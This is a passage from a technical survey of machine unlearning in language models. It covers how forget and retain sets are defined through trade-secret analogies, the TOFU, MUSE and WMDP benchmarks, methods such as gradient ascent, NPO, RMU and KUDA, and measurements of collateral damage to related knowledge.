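An isolated private fact, such as someone's home address, is the easiest target to specify. The nearest legal equivalent is a customer list, to which the American Law Institute applies the ordinary tests of value and secrecy. If anyone can easily identify the likely customers for a product, their names are not a secret. A list of homeowners who pay for commercial cleaning may qualify as a trade secret because it would be hard to compile. Details of a particular customer's needs may also qualify. The customers on a delivery route usually do not, because a competitor can identify them by watching the deliveries.

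Even a simple fact may have several sources. Allstate sued Deanna Freeman over customer information after she moved to a competing insurance business. According to WilmerHale, most of the Allstate customers who had asked her for price comparisons were family and friends, whom she presumably could reach without a database. She won, and the court sanctioned Allstate for suing without a reasonable factual basis. A model might likewise have learned an address from both a leaked database and a local newspaper. Removing the database's influence would satisfy Yoon and colleagues' definition, but it would not satisfy the person who lives there, because the model could still reveal the address.

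A body of text, such as a novel, is easier to delimit, though how much must be removed depends on the reason for removing it. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the ideas, so a publisher may be content if the model cannot reproduce the book. A firm whose confidential manual ended up in the training data would also want the information in it removed. The nearest legal remedy, an order to return documents, covers only the text.

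A hazardous capability, such as knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, consists of many facts and procedures, many of which are harmless alone. Its legal counterpart is process know-how, which can be a trade secret even if every component is well known, provided that the combination is secret. The American Law Institute notes that a product or working model often defines the secret when the information is technical, as the shoe-cloth machine in *Junker* would have. Developers have no such object to define a hazardous capability, so they collect documents about the subject and hope that unlearning them also removes the capability.

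These targets also need different degrees of removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that suppressing outputs is normally enough for copyrighted text, because the danger is that the model will reproduce it. Hazardous knowledge, the hardest target to define, has to be truly forgotten in the paper's view, because a determined attacker may have access to the weights. The paper places private data between the two.

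### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP can measure

Researchers usually compare unlearning methods on benchmarks, which are standard collections of data and test questions. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent evaluated their methods with forget and retain sets. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 per cent. *K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the dominant three. These three correspond roughly to the three kinds of target.

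TOFU tests the removal of facts. It has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Because models have no prior knowledge of these authors, researchers first train a model on all of them. They then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026).

Because the authors are invented, researchers can build a filtered baseline with little compute by training another model on only the authors to be kept. TOFU's main score is based on the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, then checks whether the ratios for the forgotten authors look the same in the unlearned model and the baseline. A model that refuses to answer but still assigns much higher probability to the correct answers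 than to the wrong ones should fail.

However, TOFU's invented authors have few connections to the rest of the model's training data, whereas real people appear in news reports and other people's biographies. *FAME* (2025) adds that TOFU is only in English and requires removing everything about a person at once. TOFU therefore cannot show whether a method could remove an author's address but keep information about the author's books. Yoon and colleagues also cite later papers that left out the baseline, TOFU's best feature, and judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the answers.

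In MUSE, the target for removal is a collection of text from either BBC News or the Harry Potter books, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Among other things, MUSE tests whether the model recites the text, whether it can answer questions about the contents, and whether an outsider can work out that the text was in the training data. *EvoMU* (2026) explains that, for the third test, the news collection includes separate articles as examples of text the model never trained on. The first two tests let MUSE distinguish a publisher's complaint about wording from a firm's complaint about content.

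Its scores for recitation and knowledge are harder to interpret. They measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text, and a lower score counts as better. Yoon and colleagues object that a model trained without the forget set might still get some answers partly right, while one that refuses everything would score close to zero. This almost certainly matters for Harry Potter, since a model could learn much of the plot from reviews and fan sites without being trained on the novels.

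WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers hazardous capabilities. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The model learned this material during its general training, so researchers have no added dataset to subtract and, in practice, no baseline model trained on data with the material filtered out. The biology forget set contains the scientific papers from which WMDP's creators built the questions, and the cybersecurity forget set contains passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set contains general biology papers and general computing passages. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the aim as unlearning a whole domain rather than specific documents or identities.

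Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25 per cent right. A fall towards that level shows that the model no longer reliably picks the correct answers, but not that the knowledge has gone. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a method can cause this fall by disturbing how the model ranks a few candidate answers, while the information stays readable in its internal activity. Multiple-choice questions also measure capability only roughly, because someone can know many facts about a procedure without being able to carry it out. And because the test is based on the biology papers, a method that damages only what those papers cover can appear to have removed knowledge of the whole field.

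Thaker and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem. Some benchmarks provide no forget data for a general concept, so the test questions define it. A developer can then fit a method to those questions and leave the rest of the subject in the model. The WMDP paper warned that its benchmark alone could give "a false sense of model safety", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP.

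*K-Bench* criticises all three benchmarks for testing only one output channel. This matters more now that many models work as agents, which can write files and operate other software. A fact that no longer appears in a model's answers could still appear in a file the model writes.

### Questions that belong in both sets

These benchmarks mostly keep their forget and retain questions well apart, which makes unlearning look easier than it is. When the two are close, it can be unclear what a good result would be. Thaker and colleagues list college-level virology among the subjects that WMDP uses to check what a model has retained. A model that loses some virology may have lost knowledge it should have kept, or it may have forgotten what it was supposed to forget.

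*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example, in which a user asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question could go in either the forget set or the retain set. Somebody has to decide which use matters more, and better drafting would not settle that.

To test overlap on a larger scale, Hu and colleagues joined questions from the two sets. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which is from a different series of novels. A model never trained on Harry Potter should still be able to answer the second question. But across the Harry Potter tests, unlearned models reproduced only about half as much of the original answer, or less, when the question was paired with a forget question. Some of this drop may be due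 to the pairing itself. Hu and colleagues give no comparable score for the original model, and in one of their examples the original model's statement of Euler's theorem also changes when another question comes first.

They also replaced wrong answers in ordinary multiple-choice questions with terms from the forget set. For instance, one option in an algebra question became "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. Accuracy held up under most methods but dropped considerably under one, which suggests that this method had trained the model to react to the target's vocabulary. That would make the model less useful to virologists, who use the same vocabulary routinely.

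### Two forget sets for one recipe

Suppose a bakery makes a rye loaf that stays soft for a week. It pours near-boiling water over part of the flour, a common technique called scalding, then lets the mixture rest with malt before making the dough. The secret is its particular combination of quantities, times and temperatures. A developer has mistakenly trained a language model on the bakery's internal documents, and the bakery wants the secret removed from the model.

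A narrow forget set might contain the recipe card and twenty questions that quote it. A broad one might contain the whole staff manual and every web page about rye bread in the training data. Either would probably leave some of the trade secret in the model and also remove general knowledge that the model should keep.

| | Narrow forget set | Broad forget set |
|---|---|---|
| What the model may wrongly keep | The head baker's email explaining the method in his own words; the same quantities in ounces; a work schedule that reveals the resting time | The work schedule, if it is in the payroll files and not the manual; a Polish translation of the card, if the developer searched only in English |
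| What the model may wrongly lose | Ordinary advice on the card, such as letting the loaf cool before slicing it | Scalding in general; why rye dough is sticky; other bakers' recipes; the manual's pages on hygiene and allergens |

If the test questions also come from the recipe card, unlearning the narrow set could get a perfect score while the model retains the contents of the baker's email. The broad set resembles a legal claim to "knowledge of how to bake soft rye bread", which would fail for the same reasons as Coda's claim.

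Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, call this the "suppression-scope dilemma" and put a number on the cost of going too broad. For a given question, let A be the set of answers that a method suppresses. Let ρ be the probability that the filtered baseline would give an answer in A, and let α be the highest probability that the method allows. If α is smaller than ρ, the unlearned model must differ from the baseline by at least ρ − α. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers. The proof is short, because A is itself a set with a gap of at least that size.)

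Suppose a home baker asks how to keep rye bread moist, and the baseline would recommend scalding 30 per cent of the time. If the broad forget set lowers that to 5 per cent, the unlearned model is at least 25 percentage points away from the baseline on this question, whatever method is used. There is no such formula for a forget set that is too narrow, but if A leaves out the head baker's wording, nothing in the method stops the model from using it.

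Judges face a similar choice when they write an injunction to protect a secret with unclear boundaries. The American Law Institute allows them to forbid a somewhat broader or narrower field than the secret itself, after weighing the owner's protection against the defendant's right to know what is forbidden. When a secret is narrow and close to public information, the Institute advises matching the injunction closely to the secret. For the bakery, the forget set would then contain the card, the email and other versions of the same recipe, and the retain set would contain many scalded rye bread recipes from other people.

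## How do unlearning methods try to spare general ability?

Once a developer has a forget set and a retain set, an algorithm uses them to change the model's weights. Most algorithms work on both sets at once, and the developer picks a number that determines how much forgetting counts relative to retaining.

Let θ stand for all the model's weights, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log p. A model that is 90 per cent sure of the right token has a loss of about 0.1, and one that is 10 per cent sure has a loss of about 2.3. L(θ; F) is the average loss over the tokens in the forget set, and L(θ; R) is the same average for the retain set. The algorithm looks for weights that make this total as small as possible:

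J(θ) = L(θ; R) − λ L(θ; F)

The term L(θ; R) protects general ability, because J rises whenever the model gets worse at the retain set. The forget term has a minus sign, so J falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. λ is a positive weight, and a larger λ means more forgetting and less protection. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) write the problem this way in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the weight on the retain term instead in *KUDA*, which is equivalent.

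To lower J, the software computes the gradient of J, which shows how J would change if any one weight increased slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers J, and repeats the process. The main methods differ mostly in their forget term.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, drops the protective term and minimises −L(θ; F) alone. It adjusts the weights to increase the loss on F, where ordinary training would decrease it, in the hope of running training backwards. This can change every weight in the model, and nothing in the method protects general ability. Developers therefore usually add L(θ; R), which gives the J above, and researchers call this version gradient difference.

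Shankar and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient ascent sends the model down a new path instead of reversing its training, and leaves much of its internal representation of the target intact. Gradient ascent also has no natural end, because the loss −log p grows without limit as p, the probability the model gives a forgotten token, approaches zero. The algorithm can therefore always increase the loss by making that token even less likely.

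Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The model briefly moved closer to the filtered baseline, then away, while its general usefulness dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. They called this "catastrophic collapse" and found no clear pattern in when a developer should stop to avoid it. Adding the retain loss did not solve the problem, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* cites evidence that the ascent term tends to dominate the updates.

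Wybitul and colleagues sensibly stop unlearning when the model's loss on the forget set exceeds that of a filtered baseline by a small margin, because any further rise reflects damage to the model rather than removal of the target. This rule requires a baseline, which they could train because their models were small.

Even if unlearning stops at the right time, making the forget-set answers as unlikely as possible is a flawed goal. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with a TOFU question about Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author whose father was a radiologist. Asked which of his books most shows his father's influence, a filtered baseline made up a plausible title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, while a collapsed model answered "keen keen keen". The original model assigned the gibberish a lower likelihood than the invented title,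 so an objective based only on low likelihood would favor the gibberish. Lu and colleagues also show that a filtered baseline assigns much higher likelihoods to some forget-set answers than to others, depending on how well the retained data explain them, so driving them all as low as possible overshoots that baseline.

Their alternative trains a classifier to guess whose data a response came from, then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for responses that the classifier does not trace to the forget set. The ideal score is zero for every example, so there is no need to guess the right loss for each one. But the method assumes that the training data come from identifiable owners, which is not true of hazardous knowledge scattered across the web.

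### Weighted gradient ascent

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced much of the damage from gradient ascent to its use of the gradient of log p, where p is the probability the model gives a token. This gradient equals the gradient of p divided by p. Dividing by p gives a token a larger share of the update as it becomes less likely, so gradient ascent puts the most weight on tokens the model has already forgotten.

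Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's loss by p^γ, where the exponent γ is a number the developer chooses. Its forget term is minus λ times the average of

p^γ · (−log p)

over the tokens of the forget set. In the version that Wybitul and colleagues use, the protective term is still L(θ; R). Any weight in the model can still change.

When γ = 1, each token's weight is its probability, so a token with probability 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with probability 0.1. In a paper on flu viruses, the 0.9 token might be the name of a protein that the model has learned to expect, and the 0.1 token might be "however", chosen arbitrarily over "but". Making "however" less likely would remove no knowledge of viruses, but it could easily affect how the model writes about everything else. The protein's name reflects what the model has learned about viruses, and as unlearning lowers the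 name's probability, its weight falls too, so the algorithm suppresses it less strongly.

How strongly the method favours well-learned tokens depends on γ. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every candidate token a raw score. If the weight p^γ stays fixed during each update, the downward push on the correct token's score is p^γ · (1 − p):

| Probability of the token | Gradient ascent | Weighted, γ = 1 | Weighted, γ = 5 |
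|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | almost 0 |

Plain gradient ascent pushes the token with probability 0.1 nine times as hard as the one with probability 0.9. With γ = 1, the ninefold difference in weight exactly offsets this, so both tokens get the same push. The well-learned token gets a harder push only when γ is greater than 1, and Wang and colleagues used 5 or 7 in their TOFU experiments.

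They describe the weighting as a form of early stopping applied to each token separately. It spares general ability indirectly, by preventing needless forgetting, but contains no information about what the model should keep. When they removed 20 of TOFU's 200 authors from a Llama 2 model, a score for knowledge of the remaining authors fell from 0.83 to 0.66 with weighting and to zero without it, even though both runs had a protective term.

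### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 as a remedy for catastrophic collapse. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation, which trains chatbots on pairs of answers in which people preferred one and rejected the other. NPO uses only rejected answers, namely those in the forget set.

Let P be the probability that the current model gives to a whole answer in the forget set, and P₀ the probability that the original model gave it. The forget term is the average of

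(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Minimising this pushes P down, as gradient ascent does. But the expression can never fall below zero, so the algorithm gains less and less from pushing an answer that is already unlikely.

NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β), where P is the answer's current probability and P₀ is its probability at the start. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. As β approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a simple statistical classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves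 them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

NPO can also change all the weights, and the formula above has no term to protect general ability. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by adding the retain loss L(θ; R). This version of NPO was the only method they tested that could forget 20 of the 200 TOFU authors, pass the benchmark's comparison with the filtered baseline, and keep most of the model's usefulness.

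In their experiments, raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 made the model more useful, as expected, but surprisingly also improved forgetting. They suspect that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO makes the facts wrong, so the model answers fluently but with the wrong name, much as the baseline would. Beyond 2, usefulness kept rising but forgetting got worse.

Later work has mostly refined the weighting. NPO gives one weight to a whole answer, even though a few tokens may carry all its information. Wang and colleagues applied the same formula token by token, which generally improved both removal and retention. They still recommend weighted gradient ascent as the default, because it performs about as well and has only one setting to tune.

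### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on the model's internal activity instead. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers called activations and passes an updated list to the next layer. In each layer, an attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token on its own.

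The developer picks one layer. Let h(x) be its activations when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) the activations that the original model had there. Let u be a list of random numbers of the same length, and c a number that sets how large the target should be. RMU minimises

average over F of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + λ · average over R of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. In this formula λ multiplies the protective term, so a larger λ means more protection.

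The forget term pushes the chosen layer's activations towards the same meaningless pattern whenever the model processes hazardous text, leaving later layers little usable information. The protective term keeps the activations for retained text close to their original values. Training changes only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it, which also limits the damage to general ability.

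RMU is sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues got better results from a middle layer than from an early or late one, and found that a badly chosen c could work against the unlearning. When they combined NPO with different protective terms, RMU's did poorly, and a term that penalises changes in the model's next-token probabilities on retained text worked best.

Another weakness is that the random target doesn't account for what each part of the activations does. If the same numbers help to represent both a dangerous technique and an ordinary one, RMU scrambles them anyway. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a successor that disturbs features more selectively.

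### Weight divergence regularisation

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, proposed a method that does not use the forget set at all. They had noticed that unlearning was easier to reverse when it left the weights close to their original values, so they made distance from those values a goal in itself. In the form that Wybitul and colleagues apply to language models, the method minimises

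L(θ; R) − λ · √(average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²)

where θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θ₀ᵢ is its value before unlearning, and the average runs over all the weights. The square root is roughly the typical distance that a weight has moved.

Unlearning pushes every weight in the network to change in whatever direction least increases the retain loss L(θ; R), the term that protects general ability. This loss alone determines what the model keeps. The model loses the target knowledge only because nothing in the retain set protects it, and anything else the retain set omits is equally unprotected.

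This was less risky in the original experiments, because Siddiqui and colleagues worked with small image classifiers and their retain set was all of the training data except the forget set. Even so, the methods that best resisted reversal had the lowest accuracy on new images. For a large language model, the retain set is only a small sample of what the model learned.

### What the retain set leaves out

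The other protective terms have a milder form of the same limitation. L(θ; R) is an average over the documents in R. If an update ruins the model's knowledge of kidney disease but leaves its predictions on those documents unchanged, J does not rise, so nothing in the algorithm prevents the update. The forget term may well cause such an update if kidney disease shares concepts and vocabulary with the target.

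Wybitul and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They trained small models on Wikipedia and then made them unlearn its biology articles. The retain set covered subjects such as history, geography, culture and the sciences unrelated to biology. Articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. This adjacent knowledge, which they describe as "left undefended", degraded more than knowledge of the retained subjects.

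Some protection extends beyond the documents in R. A model that has to keep predicting history articles must keep its grammar, and it will probably keep much of its knowledge about history that those articles do not mention. But the developer cannot directly control how far this protection extends, and it is likely to be weakest for knowledge close to the target, where the forget term has the strongest effect.

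Trade secret law and unlearning have opposite defaults. Bicknell could use everything he knew about guidance systems unless Dynamics Research proved that a particular part of it was secret. Unlearning is only sure to preserve what somebody thought to put in the retain set, so a model's knowledge of medicine may suffer if nobody included medical text.

Adding medical articles to the retain set should help, but the developer has to foresee which subjects are at risk. And as the retained examples get closer to the target, the forget and retain terms start to conflict. If both sets contain passages about how a toxin affects nerves, the forget term lowers the probability of those words while the retain term raises it, and changing λ only determines which effect is stronger.

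### KUDA and the direction of the update

Fang and colleagues make a similar point about λ geometrically. An update has a direction as well as a size. If part of it points against retention, changing λ can shrink that part relative to the rest but cannot reliably remove it.

KUDA, short for Knowledge Unlearning by Deviating Representation, tries to remove the part of an unlearning update that would damage what the developer wants to keep, and to apply the rest. It does this in full-sized models, but the idea is easier to see in a model with only two weights. Suppose forgetting the target requires moving the weights by 3 and 4, and the answers the developer wants to keep depend only on the first weight. Halving the update to 1.5 and 2 halves the damage but also halves the forgetting. Dropping the 3 and keeping the 4 avoids the damage and keeps most of the forgetting.

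Fang and colleagues first look for the layers that store facts. They give the model a factual prompt, add noise to the input so that the model gets the answer wrong, and then restore the original activations of one component at a time. If restoring a layer's feed-forward part makes the right answer much more likely, that part presumably helps supply the fact. They do this once per model, using 1,000 general factual statements, and choose a run of neighbouring layers that score well.

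KUDA's forget term makes the activations for hazardous text less similar in direction to what they were, without steering them towards a random target as RMU does. Its protective term, like RMU's, penalises changes in the activations for retained text. KUDA then filters the combined update. For each chosen layer, the software records the inputs k that the final feed-forward matrix W receives when the original model reads retained text. If an update ΔW satisfies k·ΔW = 0, then

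k·(W + ΔW) = k·W

and the matrix gives the same output as before for that input. The software therefore removes the parts of the update that would act on the main directions of the retained inputs.

If KUDA allowed changes only along directions where the retained inputs are exactly zero, it would block much of the forgetting, because the target and the retained knowledge share some directions. KUDA therefore allows changes along a direction if the retained inputs are weak enough along it, as set by a threshold, τ. Although KUDA has no λ, the developer still has to choose a trade-off, because a smaller τ protects more of the retained knowledge but removes less of the target.

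On MUSE's news collection, KUDA preserved knowledge of the retained articles much better than RMU or NPO. The model's score on questions about those articles fell from 55.0 to 53.1 with KUDA, to 39.0 with RMU and to 41.3 with NPO. But on questions about the forgotten articles, KUDA's model scored 0.3, while a baseline model that had never trained on them scored 33.3. The paper's scoring obscures this problem because it follows MUSE in treating any score below the baseline's as complete forgetting. By the stricter standard of matching the baseline, KUDA removed far too much. On the Harry Potter books it came much closer, with 26.7 against the baseline's 28.9, and its score on the retained material fell from 67.0 to 62.0.

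KUDA still depends on the retain set to define what it protects. In their tests on hazardous knowledge, Fang and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. A filter built from general articles may do little to protect performance on the inputs that matter to a virologist or a security engineer.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) addresses this weakness by building the filter from legitimate questions close to the target. The questions come from ConceptGuard, a benchmark of 2,595 pairs, each with a hazardous request and a harmless one from the same field. In cybersecurity, for instance, checking that a patch works is close to exploiting the flaw it fixes. Using such questions resembles the bakery's best option, a retain set full of other people's recipes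 for scalded rye bread.

Ronchetti feeds 2,076 of the harmless questions through the model and finds the main directions of the activations they produce. If the columns of a matrix V are those directions, the filter is

Q = I − VVᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. For any activation h made up entirely of the protected directions, Qh = 0. An update that acts on Qh instead of h therefore cannot affect it. In most of the experiments, V covers 95 per cent of the strength of the harmless activations, so up to 5 per cent remains exposed.

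In the layers Ronchetti chose to edit, the protected directions took up only about 8 per cent of the space, so the filter still left room for unlearning. That share depends on how much one protects. In a separate test on the middle and later layers, protecting 99 per cent of the activation strength from 500 questions used 59 per cent of the space.

The method has two versions. Projected LoRA adds a small trainable component to the attention part of the last quarter of the layers and trains it by gradient ascent on hazardous cybersecurity text, with a cap on the loss to prevent collapse. The filter passes only the unprotected part of each activation to this component. Closed-Form Weight Surgery involves no training. It finds the main directions of the activations for hazardous text and subtracts their effect from the existing weights, with the filter again limiting the change to the unprotected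 part.

Projected LoRA worked best on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The share of hazardous requests the model complied with fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, and it still complied with every harmless one. But its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and Ronchetti acknowledges that the underlying facts remained. Projected LoRA also seems to work only on models that already tend to refuse hazardous requests. SmolLM3-3B complied with almost all of them both before and after unlearning. Weight Surgery reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance much less than Projected LoRA did.

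The evidence that harmless ability survived is weaker than it looks, because Ronchetti's "boundary accuracy" counts how often a model complies with a harmless question, whether or not the answer is good. All four models scored close to 100 per cent on it before and after unlearning. On Granite-4.2-3B, Projected LoRA did reduce hazardous knowledge substantially, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent on the WMDP questions. But accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent, while boundary accuracy went from 99.6 to 99.8 per cent. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or NPO, so it is also unclear whether they would have damaged general ability more.

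## How much other knowledge is damaged?

Researchers can test directly whether a model's target knowledge is separable from its legitimate skills by unlearning the target and measuring what else the model loses. The answer depends heavily on what they measure. The best-known results, from 2024, look excellent on a broad knowledge test but poor in the subjects closest to the target.

### What RMU did to virology

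Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. RMU scrambles a layer's activations on hazardous text. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model got right before and after RMU. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
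| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on the targeted knowledge fell nearly to the level of guessing, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by only one or two points. This was a real advance over an earlier method called SSD, which lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 17 points and still left its biosecurity score at 50.

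But after unlearning, Zephyr and Yi scored no better than chance on virology, and all three models lost at least 20 points in computer security. Mixtral kept the most virology, but it also kept slightly more of the knowledge it was meant to lose. MMLU tests virology with ordinary exam questions, and Li and colleagues treat the drop as a lack of precision, though a developer might want some of this loss.

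The damage was fairly local. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability, and Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemical security questions stayed at 45.8. But RMU's effect extended beyond the questions in the benchmark. Li and colleagues had held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr was about as accurate on these as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning. Developers want unlearning to spread to hazardous facts that nobody listed, but the same tendency probably made it spread to virology too.

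A large loss in one subject barely changes an average over many. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, Yi's 35-point fall in virology would lower its overall score by about 0.6 points. In a web summary of the project's first version, which used a forerunner of RMU, Li and colleagues described MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched", which was roughly true of the average.

Li and colleagues also tried RMU on ordinary academic subjects, and the damage to related subjects varied widely. When they removed international and professional law from Zephyr, its score on those subjects fell from 56.7 to 27.8, and its score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3 to 37.0. Removing school economics cut the target score by a similar amount, from 60.2 to 27.3, but econometrics only fell from 45.6 to 41.2. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score from 34.6 to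 29.2. The model had started less than ten points above guessing in mathematics and lost more than half of that margin, though Li and colleagues call the change a small variation.

The model and the algorithm were the same each time, but the pair of subjects differed. Jurisprudence presumably shares far more vocabulary and argument with professional law than econometrics does with school economics.

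The damage is partly due to the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers and computing passages for this set, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because text close to the target knowledge helped the model relearn it. Training with Wikitext did not specifically preserve knowledge of virology.

Average MMLU accuracy is still a standard measure of this damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports a method that removes more biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from two models than RMU does and leaves them with slightly higher MMLU scores. The paper describes the test as focused on topics similar to the targets, but it reports only one average for each model, which could be slightly higher even if the model had lost an entire specialty.

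### Six models that learned the same biology

Researchers have long suspected that collateral damage comes from entanglement, the degree to which target and retained knowledge share structure inside the model. Until recently the evidence was indirect, because experiments varied the data or the unlearning algorithm but not the model itself. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) remove patterns common to many texts from the activations and gradients before computing the unlearning update. They report that this removes the target knowledge without disrupting general performance. The result is consistent with the entanglement explanation, but the algorithm may have performed well for other reasons.

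In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues varied the model instead, training six versions of their small Wikipedia model. Each had 254 million parameters and was trained on about 3.7 billion tokens, with biology articles making up about 3.7 per cent of the text. One model was trained normally throughout. The other five were trained with selective gradient masking, a technique that steers chosen knowledge into a small reserved part of the network, for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of their training steps respectively.

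To check that this had changed the entanglement, they ran test passages from different subjects through each model and compared the activations in its final layer. Passages that produce activations in the same region are represented in similar ways, so biology is less entangled with other subjects when its passages form a separate cluster. On three statistical measures, more masking separated biology further from everything else, with the biggest increase between 40 and 60 per cent masking.

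Wybitul and colleagues then applied weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularisation and RMU to all six models, without giving the algorithms any information about how the models had learned. They tried four to six settings for each method and ran each setting five times. Because harsher settings cause more forgetting and more damage, they compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, the point where the average loss on biology had risen by 0.4. A model at that point typically gives the right next token about two-thirds of the probability it gave before. They measured damage as the rise in loss on other subjects there.

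| Method | Saving on retained subjects, most disentangled models against the most entangled | Result on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Cost about 4 times lower | Cost about 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Cost about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | Same ordering, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | Cost about 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

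Adjacent subjects, such as medicine, are the harder case because they were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Even so, the less entangled models lost less knowledge of them under weighted gradient ascent, and probably under weight divergence regularisation.

RMU damaged the retained subjects about a hundred times less than weight divergence regularisation did, so a fourfold reduction in that damage is small in absolute terms. On adjacent subjects, the differences were too small for Wybitul and colleagues to rank the models. These results don't necessarily contradict the damage RMU did to Zephyr's knowledge of virology, because "medicine and health" is a very broad category of Wikipedia articles. An average over that category could hide a loss in one specialty, just as the overall MMLU score can hide a loss in virology.

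The six models' results also formed two groups more than a smooth trend. Under weighted gradient ascent, the three models with at least 60 per cent masking did clearly better than the three with 40 per cent or less. Under RMU, the model with 20 per cent masking did about as well as the heavily masked ones, and nobody has explained why.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also change other properties of the model. The location of knowledge is an obvious candidate, since selective gradient masking is designed to confine knowledge to a particular part of the network. Biology in the masked models was therefore both less mixed with other subjects and more concentrated in one place. Unlike earlier studies, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the algorithm as the explanation, but it doesn't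 show how large the effect would be in a model thousands of times bigger.

### Well-connected facts

Entanglement also varies from fact to fact. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), Shah, Hu and Le asked whether a fact with many connections to other facts is harder to forget. They tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and US senators from 2000 to 2010.

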